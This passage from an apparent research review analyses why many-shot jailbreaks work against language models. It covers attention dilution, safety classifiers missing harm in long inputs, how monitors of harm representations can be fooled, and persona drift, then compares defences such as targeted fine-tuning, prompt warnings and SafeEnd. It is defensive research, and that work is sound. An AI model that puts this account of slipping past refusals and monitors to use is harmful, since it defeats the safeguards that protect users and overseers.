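One possible cause is that a longer prompt dilutes the attention given to a safety instruction. An attention head's weights add up to one, so each added token leaves less for the others. Suppose a safety instruction gets as much attention as 1,000 tokens of ordinary text. It then gets half the total alongside 1,000 tokens of dialogue, 9% alongside 10,000, and 1% alongside 100,000, whatever the dialogue says. The start-token mechanism that Anil and colleagues describe uses the same arithmetic, but there the examples themselves gain influence.

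The best measurements of this come from safety classifiers, the models that screen prompts and replies for harmful content. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately, on harmful passages placed in neutral Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the average share of harmful passages they caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the whole input was filled with copies of the harmful passage to isolate the effect of length, detection fell less, from 85% to 68%. Most of the decline therefore came from dilution by other text, and a smaller part from length itself.

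Attention followed the same pattern in six classifiers that the team examined more closely. The harmful passage's share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as neutral text grew, but it did not fall when copies of the passage filled the input. Hiding everything except the passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Strengthening attention to the passage in a few selected heads also raised detection, but by at most 6.4 percentage points, so weak attention is probably not the only reason the classifiers miss the passage.

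Many-shot prompts are closer to the input full of copies, since nearly everything in them is harmful, so dilution should have relatively little effect on a classifier that reads the whole prompt. The dialogue could still draw the attention of the chat model under attack away from a safety instruction or the final request, but establishing this would require measurements on chat models.

A second possible cause is that models make poor use of the middle of long inputs. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research on this and connect it with the decline phase. The explanation fits that phase reasonably well, because most of the examples are in the middle and would lose influence as the prompt grows. It explains less well why refusals weaken, because the instruction and the request are at the two ends, the parts models use best.

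The remaining possible explanation is that safety training uses mostly short conversations. A model that learned to refuse in exchanges of a few hundred tokens has had little training in refusing after 100,000. *LongGuard* makes this point about classifiers, which are trained and tested almost entirely on short text. Hadeliya and colleagues offer it as a possible reason long inputs impair agents. Neither paper tests this explanation by varying the length of the training data.

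This explanation fits the inconsistent results better than the other two. Training that never covered long inputs leaves a model's behaviour on them unpredictable, so some models may refuse more and others less. It would also explain the reversal in Llama 3.1 8B if Meta's training against many-shot jailbreaking taught the model to refuse harmful requests after long runs of harmful exchanges but not after long runs of harmless ones. A developer could test this by adding long, harmless conversations that end in harmful requests to the safety training, then measuring whether essays and mock Latin still change how often the model refuses.

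## What changes inside the model: the request, the task or the speaker

A model that answers a harmful request after two hundred fabricated exchanges has the same weights as when it refused the request alone. The change must therefore lie in its activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. The three explanations give reasons for a change but don't settle which activations change. There are four main possibilities, and several could hold at once:

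- Lost recognition: the model no longer represents the request as harmful.
- New task: it recognises the harm but takes its task to be answering whatever comes next.
- New speaker: it changes its view of who the assistant is, from one that declines harmful requests to one that answers them.
- Failed refusal: it recognises the harm and keeps the same task and speaker, but recognition no longer leads to refusal.

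The model clearly misreads the request only if it no longer recognises the request as harmful. A model that takes on a new task may be correctly inferring that task from a misleading context, as the Bayesian explanation holds.

A monitor that checks whether the model internally represents a request as harmful could catch the attack only if the attack leaves that representation intact.

Measurement alone can't separate all four explanations. If lost recognition is the cause, the internal signs of harm and of refusal should both fade. Under the other three explanations, the sign of harm should stay while the sign of refusal fades. To tell those three apart, an experimenter has to change one part of the activations and check whether the model refuses again.

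### A harmful request drifts towards the harmless ones

For each token, a model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers often look for a direction in it by averaging the lists over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average over many harmless ones. A new prompt's position along this direction shows which group it resembles. The direction may represent something other than harm, because the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as whether the model refuses them.

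*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most. Chen and colleagues fitted two axes to a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts with no earlier dialogue. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful exchanges before a fixed harmful request and projected the activations at the final token onto these axes.

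Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. After one exchange, the request lay among the harmful prompts. With each increase in the number of exchanges tested, it moved closer to the harmless ones, and at 16 it formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues conclude that the request crosses a boundary between harmful and harmless that the model learned in safety training, which, taken at face value, means the model no longer recognises the request as harmful.

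The paper describes the movement as near-linear, with each exchange adding a small, consistent shift. But the number of exchanges doubled at each step, so evenly spaced clusters would mean that each further exchange adds a smaller shift than the one before.

The drift also seems to happen faster than the change in behaviour. It was complete by 16 exchanges, but in the same paper Qwen2.5 7B answered only 22% of harmful requests after 32. The comparison is rough, because the drift plots follow a fixed request and the success rate covers a whole benchmark, but it suggests that a request can look harmless on these two axes while the model still refuses most of the time.

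Two axes also show only a small part of the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions in a model this size. The request may have moved much further along some of the other dimensions. Because the experiment varied only the number of harmful exchanges, it can't show whether harmless exchanges of the same length would have moved the request as well.

The experiment observed the drift but did not test whether it causes compliance. If it does, pushing the activations back towards the harmful side should restore refusal. The axes were fitted to harmful and harmless prompts, but a safety-trained model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so the axes may track refusal rather than harm.

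### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

Work on shorter prompts shows that this doubt is serious. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the special tokens that follow it, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

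The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the later position, they grouped by whether the model refused. The few tokens between the two positions seem to matter for refusal, since leaving them out lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96% to 59%.

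The team then took a direction for harm from the earlier position and a direction for refusal from the later one. Adding either to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests, so this alone did not show that the two directions represented different things. To separate them, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

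When asked whether a request about how to "kill the lights" in a room is harmful, the model should reply "No", a word that refusals also use. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". The harm direction therefore changed the model's judgement, while the refusal direction mainly changed its readiness to decline.

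After separating the two signals, Zhao and colleagues tested which one a successful jailbreak removes. They counted a model as recognising that a request was harmful if, averaged over the layers, the request's activations were closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of successful attack prompts that each model still recognised as harmful.

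| Type of attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string added to the request | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Request placed in a fixed template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Request reworded to persuade | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

Persuasive rewording often stopped the models, particularly Llama 2 7B, from recognising that a request was harmful, but the optimised strings hardly ever did. The effect of a single type of attack can also depend on the model, as the row for templates shows. The table doesn't cover many-shot prompts, so we can't tell from it whether they stop a model from recognising harm, but it does show that a jailbreak can succeed even when the model still recognises the harm.

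Refusal can also fail without any attack in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues in which removing a single direction from a model's activations suppressed its refusals. This shows that failed refusal is enough to produce harmful answers, but not that fabricated dialogue works by making refusal fail.

*HARC* (2026) studies the separation between harm and refusal in the same two models as the drift experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Measurements in Llama show that the directions for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers. *HARC* offers the still unconfirmed hypothesis that some successful jailbreaks exploit this gap by pushing the activations to where the refusal signal is weak, whether or not the harm signal remains.

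Chen and colleagues took the activations in their drift plots from the final token of the prompt. If that was the last token of the model's chat template, the evidence from Zhao and colleagues suggests that it mainly encodes refusal. The drift would then show that the model was becoming less likely to refuse, which the success rates had already shown, and it would fit all four possibilities equally well.

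Another result from Zhao and colleagues is in tension with the view that fabricated dialogue acts as temporary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their recognition of harm hardly changed, and the team reports a similar result for the representation of refusal. If sixteen exchanges in a prompt affected the activations as fine-tuning does, they should cause just as little change. The two groups used different models and measures, so this result does not refute the view.

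### When the history looks innocent

A gradual attack called Crescendo is a clearer case of lost recognition. It reaches a harmful answer through a series of innocent-looking questions, and the model writes all the replies itself. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined five successful conversations with Llama 3 8B and with a version of it given extra training against jailbreaks.

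The researchers held the final, harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. They then ran a small classifier on the activations for each token of the answer. They had trained it on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each a single question and reply, and it classified tokens from held-out exchanges with at least 99.7% accuracy.

The classifier rated the same words as less harmful as the history grew. In four of the five conversations, the share of tokens it classified as harmful fell sharply as soon as the team restored one earlier turn. Replacing the history with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal raised that share again. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each question keeps the model's activations in a region associated with harmless text, so they never trigger a refusal.

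They concede that the classifier may be detecting some difference other than harm, since it learned only from single exchanges. They also plotted the activations on two axes, as Chen and colleagues later did, but in the ordinary Llama model those axes captured 6.7% of the variation. That figure comes from a different model and from the tokens of an answer, but it shows how much such a plot can leave out.

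The result can't be assumed to hold for many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo deliberately uses a harmless-looking history, so it's unsurprising that the final answer looks harmless too. A many-shot history is openly harmful, and if it affected the model's recognition of harm at all, a hundred questions about crime would more naturally make the next one look worse. The drift towards the harmless side is therefore easier to explain as the model becoming less likely to refuse than as the model failing to recognise harm.

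The same experiments also give evidence about the role of the speaker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put a whole Crescendo conversation into a single user message, with no assistant tags, the classifier's readings hardly changed. They also blocked the final answer from attending to the model's earlier replies. In some conversations this made the answer look more harmful. In others it made little difference, which suggests that the user's questions had most of the influence on how harmful the answer looked.

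Who said what hardly matters for Crescendo, but it does matter for many-shot jailbreaking, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the many-shot attack weakened considerably in that model once the attacker could no longer use genuine role tags. Crescendo may work mainly through the subject of the conversation, and fabricated dialogue mainly through how the assistant behaves in it.

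### A compact summary of the task

Research on in-context learning suggests how a model could take on a new task without changing how it represents the request. For example, a prompt might pair banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red, then end with sky. The model has to infer that the task is to name a colour, then name the colour of the sky. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues separately found that models do this in two stages, and that a single list of numbers carries the result of the first stage to the second. Hendel's group called this list a task vector, and Todd's group called it a function vector. The toy model of Anil and colleagues is a simplified version of this idea, in which an attention head averages the examples into a summary for the later layers.

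The evidence that task vectors carry the task includes intervention experiments in which copying the summary into a prompt with no examples made the model perform simple, harmless tasks. The summary is also largely independent of the final question, so a summary that amounted to "answer the question" could coexist with an undiminished recognition that the question is harmful. The later layers would then have to reconcile the two.

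That is a mechanism for the new-task possibility, but it is still a guess that it applies to jailbreaking, because the original experiments used around ten examples of harmless tasks. A direct test would remove the summary from the activations during a many-shot prompt and check whether the model refuses again.

Attention measurements look like a promising way to watch such a summary form. When Llama 3.1 8B reads a 32-shot prompt, the share of each new exchange's attention that goes to earlier exchanges rises until about the 24th exchange, then levels off. This share is an average over every attention head in every layer.

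Much of that rise probably occurs because later exchanges have more text before them, which would increase their attention to earlier text even if the model were not using the pattern. If every token spread its attention evenly over everything up to that point, and all exchanges were the same length, the second exchange would give about 69% of its attention to the first, the tenth about 95% to its predecessors, and the 24th about 98%. Uniform attention would therefore produce both the rise and the levelling off. Averaging over all heads could also hide a single head that collects information from earlier exchanges. The measurement fits the new-task possibility, but it would fit the others too, and it did not test the effect of changing the model's attention.

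Behavioural experiments can help narrow down what task the model might be learning. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmful exchanges with harmless ones in which an assistant helps. They used up to 128 exchanges and 1,404 harmful requests, and the two kinds of exchange had different effects in all four models tested. If the models were learning to "answer whatever the user asks", both kinds should have had the same effect.

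Adding harmless exchanges to a fixed number of harmful ones made Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B more likely to refuse. On the fitted curves, 31 harmless exchanges roughly halved the odds of compliance in both models. They had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and raised the odds by about 12% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, whose compliance stayed low throughout.

Dai and Patel suggest that in Llama and Gemma, harmless exchanges reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. That would support the view that the jailbreak changes the speaker, since harmful exchanges would be eroding the same character. But harmless exchanges would also dilute the attack if an attention head simply averaged over all the examples, because each harmless one would reduce the share that the harmful ones contribute. This explanation doesn't require any notion of character.

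Training also affects what a model learns from the examples in its prompt. A version of OLMo that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning became more compliant with harmful requests when the prompt included harmless exchanges. This effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation. It looks as if the earlier version treated all helpfulness as one task, and preference training then led the model to treat helping with harmless requests and helping with harmful ones as separate tasks.

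In the most informative experiment, Dai and Patel gave the answers in the examples a fixed opening phrase and checked whether models copied it. Some models copied the phrase and then refused, while others complied without copying it. The first group had learned a pattern from the examples but still refused. At least in these models, learning from the dialogue is therefore separable from giving up refusal. The experiments changed only the prompt, so they can't show where either process happens inside the network.

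Dai and Patel also cite a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, which found that false or harmful examples take effect late in the network, through attention heads that copy misleading context. If many-shot prompts work the same way, the early layers would process the request much as usual and the late layers would override them. That fits the idea that the model takes on a new task or fails to refuse better than the idea that it no longer recognises the request as harmful.

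### Learning who is speaking

A changed speaker could mean that the model attributes different passages to the assistant, or that it represents the assistant as a different sort of assistant. Anil and colleagues measured the first kind of change in an experiment originally meant to explain why unfamiliar role tags don't stop the attack.

They averaged the difference between a model's activations at the user's tag and at the assistant's over 1,000 conversations to get a direction from user to assistant. They then took 100 other conversations and replaced the tags with arbitrary words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, or with the names Bob and Helen. At layer 27 of 60, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations at each new tag and this direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point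 opposite ways.

At first, the new tags were only weakly associated with the correct speakers. Over the first few exchanges, "banana" became associated with the user and "orange" with the assistant. With the ordinary tags, the similarity between tag and speaker hardly changed over the conversation, since the model had already learned what they meant.

In a harder version, the conversation began with the assistant instead of the user. In the paper's printed example, the model initially swapped the speakers, apparently because it treated the first as the user. It corrected itself as the conversation went on, so it must have been using what each speaker said as well as the order of speakers.

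This explains why an attacker doesn't need the genuine tags if the prompt is long enough, since the model works out the roles from the dialogue. The experiment shows less about safety, because the conversations came from ordinary training data and the model can correctly identify "orange" as the assistant whether or not that assistant answers harmful requests. The results support the idea that a model keeps an internal record of the speaker and updates it from context. They don't show that this record controls refusal, because the team only read the activations.

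### A different sort of assistant

Two studies from January 2026 look at the assistant's character. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then told the model it was opposite day and showed it two questions with the wrong answers. On questions not used in its training, the classifier then labelled true answers as false and false answers as true.

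An axis for ethics, which the team found in the same way, also flipped after three turns of a children's game. Someone might have used that axis to monitor the model's moral judgement. The team suspects that such axes partly track which answer the model should give under the current rules, which is usually the true or ethical one. The axes of Chen and colleagues could flip too, since they also come from prompts without any history.

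The researchers therefore trained a more robust classifier that also gave the right results on opposite day, but its results still flipped during longer conversations. In one of these, an assistant made mystical claims about chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written none of this script, but the researchers replayed it as though it had. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 95%, while its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero. Its internal representations changed in the same selective way.

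This resembles the set-up of many-shot jailbreaking because the model reads invented replies as its own and its activations reorganise to match. A conversation that Gemma actually took part in had much the same effect. When two models in the script argued over whether they were conscious, the representations shifted back and forth as the speaker changed.

Science-fiction stories, which are openly fictional, moved the representations much less than dialogue did. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemini's behaviour, where bad advice had almost no effect when the prompt presented it as a quotation from a document.

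Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as the model playing whatever role the conversation assigns to it, without changing its knowledge or beliefs. The results are good evidence that the speaker changes in the conversations they studied, but they studied only a few, and none was a many-shot attack. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. This is a reason not to draw firm conclusions from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in most of the work on harm and refusal.

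Most of the team's results are observational, and the team says it has not shown that the representations cause the answers. When it added a direction to the activations before the model answered, the same addition could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Adding a direction that restores refusal for a single request might therefore have a different effect after two hundred exchanges.

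Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report the strongest intervention on character in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as themselves. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. When a model's activations are high on this axis, the model is acting much as it does by default.

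In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away when it was emotional troubles or the nature of AI, even though nobody attempted a jailbreak. In a further test, the researchers asked Qwen to play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the model was from the assistant's end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The character of the role also matters, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

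To test for a causal effect, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from falling below a set point on the axis:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ for the model's position along it and τ for the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, the formula adds 3 along the axis. If the position is already 6, it adds nothing. With this limit applied to several neighbouring layers, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, and their scores on four tests of ability did not fall.

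A change of speaker is therefore part of why persona attacks work. This result may not extend to fabricated dialogue. A persona attack asks the model to be someone else, whereas the invented assistant in a many-shot prompt is usually polite and well organised and gives numbered steps. It behaves much like the default assistant, except that it explains things the default assistant would not, so it might sit near the assistant's end of the axis, where the limit would have no effect.

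In the simulated conversations, the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis in its next reply well, and Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. That doesn't match many-shot jailbreaking either. The latest message in a many-shot prompt is the harmful request, which is the same whether it follows one exchange or 256. If the assistant's character depended mostly on that message, adding exchanges should make little difference, but the attack depends on having many of them.

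## Whether training and prompts remove the effect or only delay it

Anil and colleagues concluded in 2024 that safety training only delays many-shot jailbreaking. In their experiments, training raised the intercept of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) curve, so an attacker needed more shots, but it did not change the exponent, so each added shot still made harmful answers more likely. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model whose curve was nearly flat. If their result holds at any prompt length, a developer can remove the weakness with a few thousand training examples, but if it holds only for short prompts, the attack will work again each time context windows get longer.

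### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues first tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers while models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary dialogues. They measured insulting answers during both kinds of training, and answers to requests about deception during reinforcement learning. Each time, the curve of NLL against the number of fabricated dialogues in the prompt moved up as training went on but did not become less steep.

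Raising the intercept, log C, can still help a lot. An increase of 1 multiplies the number of shots an attacker needs by e^(1/α), which is about 148 when α is 0.2. The team accepts that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but doubts that it will last, because an attacker who adds a second kind of jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

Reinforcement learning can also make all of a model's probabilities more extreme, which would raise the NLL of an unusual text without making the model safer. To check for this, the team recalculated Claude 2.0's NLLs for insults at several temperatures, which even out or sharpen the probabilities. The best temperature lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

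The success rates support the view that ordinary training only delays the effect. Claude 2.0 had all of its safety training and still answered between 39% and 73% of harmful requests at 205 shots.

### Training on the attack itself

The team then trained a model on many-shot prompts with 1 to 10 shots. The shots and the final question could be harmful or harmless, but the final answer was always harmless. After up to about a billion tokens of this training, the team tested the model on prompts with up to 30 shots. Harmful answers were less likely overall, but their probability still rose with each added shot at about the same rate as before.

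Reinforcement learning on the attack gave the same result. The team took a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the part of training that normally teaches harmlessness with many-shot prompts, again of up to ten shots. The model received a low score whenever the attack succeeded. Using the attack in up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference. A higher floor K would have given protection at any length, but K did not change much.

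Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. In all their attack examples, the assistant recovered at the end by refusing a harmful request or politely answering an innocent one. They mixed in ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's ability to converse and learn from examples.

| | Anil and colleagues (supervised) | Ackerman and Panickssery |
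|---|---|---|
| Shots in training | 1–10 | 8–49 for harmful requests, 8–65 for insults |
| Shots in tests | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| Amount of training | up to about 1 billion tokens | about 4,000 examples |
| Imitation role tags in training | none reported | half of the attack examples |
| Evidence after training | NLL only | NLL and judged replies |

The next table gives the percentage of inappropriate replies to the longest prompts, averaged over two judge models. These prompts had 28 shots for the third set of requests and 48 for the others. "Tags removed" means the attacker had only imitation tags.

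| Test data | Untuned | Untuned, tags removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the failures, including on two sources of requests not used in training. After fine-tuning, with genuine tags, NLL rose slightly as the number of shots increased on three of the datasets, so the harmful answers became a little less likely. It kept falling only on the first dataset, which is odd because that was one of the two sources used in training.

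### Why the two results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation tags, writing that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set, but they give no figures for that comparison. Their explanation is plausible because a model that has seen only one format of invented dialogue may learn to disregard only that format. Training on many formats means the model has to learn to disregard invented dialogue in general.

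The range of shots used in training is another possible explanation, since ten-shot training may not prepare a model for thirty. But if this were the only cause, the curve should have flattened up to ten shots, where training and testing overlapped, and Anil and colleagues report no such flattening. Their model didn't lack training either, since they used about thirty times as many tokens as the 33 million that 4,000 examples could contain at 8,192 tokens each.

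The measure may explain more of the disagreement than either, because shots can lower the NLL of a long answer just by making its wording more predictable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model always complies, and that the NLL of the wording falls from 300 at one shot to 260 at thirty. Training then cuts the chance of compliance to one in a million, whatever the number of shots. This adds 13.8 to the NLL at every number of shots, so the curve now falls from about 314 to 274, which on logarithmic axes is slightly higher and almost exactly as steep. An experimenter would report a higher intercept and an unchanged exponent, even though extra shots had no effect on compliance.

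The NLLs in the targeted training experiments were about this size, roughly 250 to 330 for harmful requests, so Anil and colleagues can't tell from them whether compliance kept rising after training on the attack.

A flat slope can also be misleading. In the same experiments, harmless examples eventually stopped making harmless answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give them and could learn nothing more from the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery tried a variant in which the model also learned to predict some of the invented assistant's harmful replies. It flattened the slopes very effectively, but they abandoned it as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

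So the judged replies deserve more weight than either set of slopes. They show that fine-tuning can make a small model nearly immune to attacks of up to 48 shots.

### Beyond 48 shots

Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on harmful requests with up to 49 shots and tested it with up to 48, so their results don't show whether the training works against attacks longer than those it included.

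For the first dataset, where some slope remained, they estimate that failures begin when the average NLL per token falls to about 1.0. They project that the fine-tuned model would reach this level at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is a small part of a modern context window. Fine-tuning would therefore only delay the failures on this dataset.

The projection is very imprecise, though. Its arithmetic implies that the slope, −0.011, is the change in log NLL per doubling of the shots. From the fitted intercept of 0.10, the line reaches zero (an NLL of 1.0) after about nine doublings, or about 550 shots. If the intercept stays the same but the slope varies by its margin of error, ±0.002, the line reaches zero at about 200 shots for the steepest slope and about 2,200 for the shallowest.

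The threshold is also doubtful. With genuine tags removed, the untuned model's NLL on this dataset fell slightly below 1.0 at 48 shots, yet only about 1% of its replies were inappropriate. By that standard, the fine-tuned model's safety behaviour might last for many more shots.

Testing the same model with more shots could have settled whether failures return, since Kim and colleagues ran it on prompts of 128,000 tokens, which would hold about 1,000 shots of the length used here. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might be enough to stop any failures that did return. But a developer would then have to extend the training with each larger context window, and a window of a million tokens holds about 8,000 such shots.

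### What the training costs

Anil and colleagues worried that a model that stops learning from harmful examples might also stop learning from useful ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a puzzle in which the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rule from examples. Each example shows a row of sixteen ones and zeros and labels each digit odd or even. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. But this is only one task, and it is fairly similar to the number sequences in the training data, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model could still learn to classify legal documents from fifty samples.

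The model also refused fewer harmless requests that look dangerous, and it refused harmful ones at least as often as before. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, its average fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within the margin of error.

The fine-tuned model's main weakness was in long harmless conversations. When judges compared the two models' replies side by side, they preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model wrote shorter explanations and fewer lists. The judges found no significant difference in appropriateness when they rated each reply on its own, so this looks like a loss of polish. More varied training conversations might fix it, as Ackerman and Panickssery expect.

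Training a model to resist long attacks can also make it refuse more harmless requests. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune models against multi-turn attacks in general. They lowered the many-shot success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 28% and 25%, respectively. But MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused on one benchmark, XSTest, from 9% to 28%. The good result from Ackerman and Panickssery may be largely due to the harmless half of their training data.

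As an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, researchers also tried adding vectors to the model's activations to mark text as coming from the user or the assistant. Their theory was that the model confuses the invented assistant's words with its own. Weak vectors had no effect on the jailbreak, and strong ones weakened it but also disrupted normal learning from examples. Teaching the model to use the vectors during fine-tuning worked no better than fine-tuning alone.

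### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add text to its input, and the position of that text matters a great deal. The table shows many-shot jailbreaking success rates in percent. The figures for Llama come from HarmBench.

| Added text | Position | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals | Start | Claude 2.0 | 61 | 54 |
| Two warnings | Start and end | Claude 2.0 | 61 | 2 |
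| One refusal | Start | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| One refusal | Middle of the shots | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 42.5 |
| One refusal | After the request | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |

The first two rows come from Anil and colleagues. For the first, they collected Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions and placed these exchanges at the start of prompts with up to 205 shots. A developer could add more refusals to match a longer attack, but they consider this impractical because the defence would have to grow with the attack.

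The second defence added a paragraph at the start warning the model that the coming question might be a trick, and a short reminder at the end to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles". The attack's success rate stayed low at every length tested. The experiment did not separate the two warnings. Since 20 refusals at the start had so little effect, the reminder at the end probably accounted for most of the improvement, but testing each warning alone would be easy and would settle the question.

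The paper's main text presents these figures as results on deception requests, but the appendix describes 256 requests from all four categories and is probably right. At 205 shots in the main experiment, the undefended model answered 73% of deception requests but averaged 59% over the four categories, close to the 61% here.

Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warnings affect ordinary use, including whether they cause needless refusals. The opening paragraph ought to limit such refusals, because it tells the model that the question may well be harmless and that it should weigh the intent.

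### One refusal after the request

The last three rows of the table come from Chen and colleagues, who call their defence SafeEnd. It adds one fixed exchange to every prompt, between the real request and the model's reply. In this exchange, a user asks how to get past security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
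|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

The protection lasted as the attack grew from 32 to 256 shots. The attack's success rate stayed at or below about 4% for Llama and was lower still for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

Performance on harmless tasks hardly fell. Across four models and seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, conversation and long documents, no score dropped by more than 0.7 points. On XSTest, Llama refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 9.0%. The largest relative change was on another set of harmless questions, where Qwen's refusal rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. The added text slowed each query by about a twentieth of a second.

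Some of these results are oddly uniform, and the paper doesn't explain why. The many-shot rates under SafeEnd all lie between 3.5% and 4.5%, although the undefended rates run from 10% to 75%. Against two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-teaming, the rate is exactly zero for every model on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues relied on an automatic judge, and they call for human evaluation and for tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. Until someone has done both, 4% is best read as the rate for attackers who don't know that SafeEnd is in use.

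### Can later text repair an earlier request?

Chen and colleagues explain the defence with their theory of implicit fine-tuning. The harmful shots push the activations for the request x away from refusal, and the added refusal pushes them back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

One argument is that a single refusal can outweigh many harmful shots because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations. On this account, a refusal shifts the activations strongly in one direction, while the harmful examples shift them weakly in scattered directions.

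This can't be right as written. These models process tokens from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The added refusal comes after the request and can't change the request's activations, so ΔZ_safe(x) is exactly zero there. Anil and colleagues used the same property to save computing time. Since later shots can't affect earlier ones, a single pass over a prompt with k shots gives the correct NLL for all k answers.

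The results on position make the problem worse for the theory. A refusal at the start or in the middle of the shots comes before the request, so it can alter the request's activations, but it helped only a little. (How little is uncertain for the start position, because the undefended 63.5% may come from prompts with a different number of shots.) A refusal after the request can't alter those activations, yet it nearly stopped the attack. The equation also adds the two pushes together, so their order shouldn't affect the result.

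A defender of the theory could redefine Z(x) as the activations where the reply begins, which do depend on the added refusal. Under that definition, the defence changes what the model does after processing the request, as any text in that position might, rather than repairing the request's representation.

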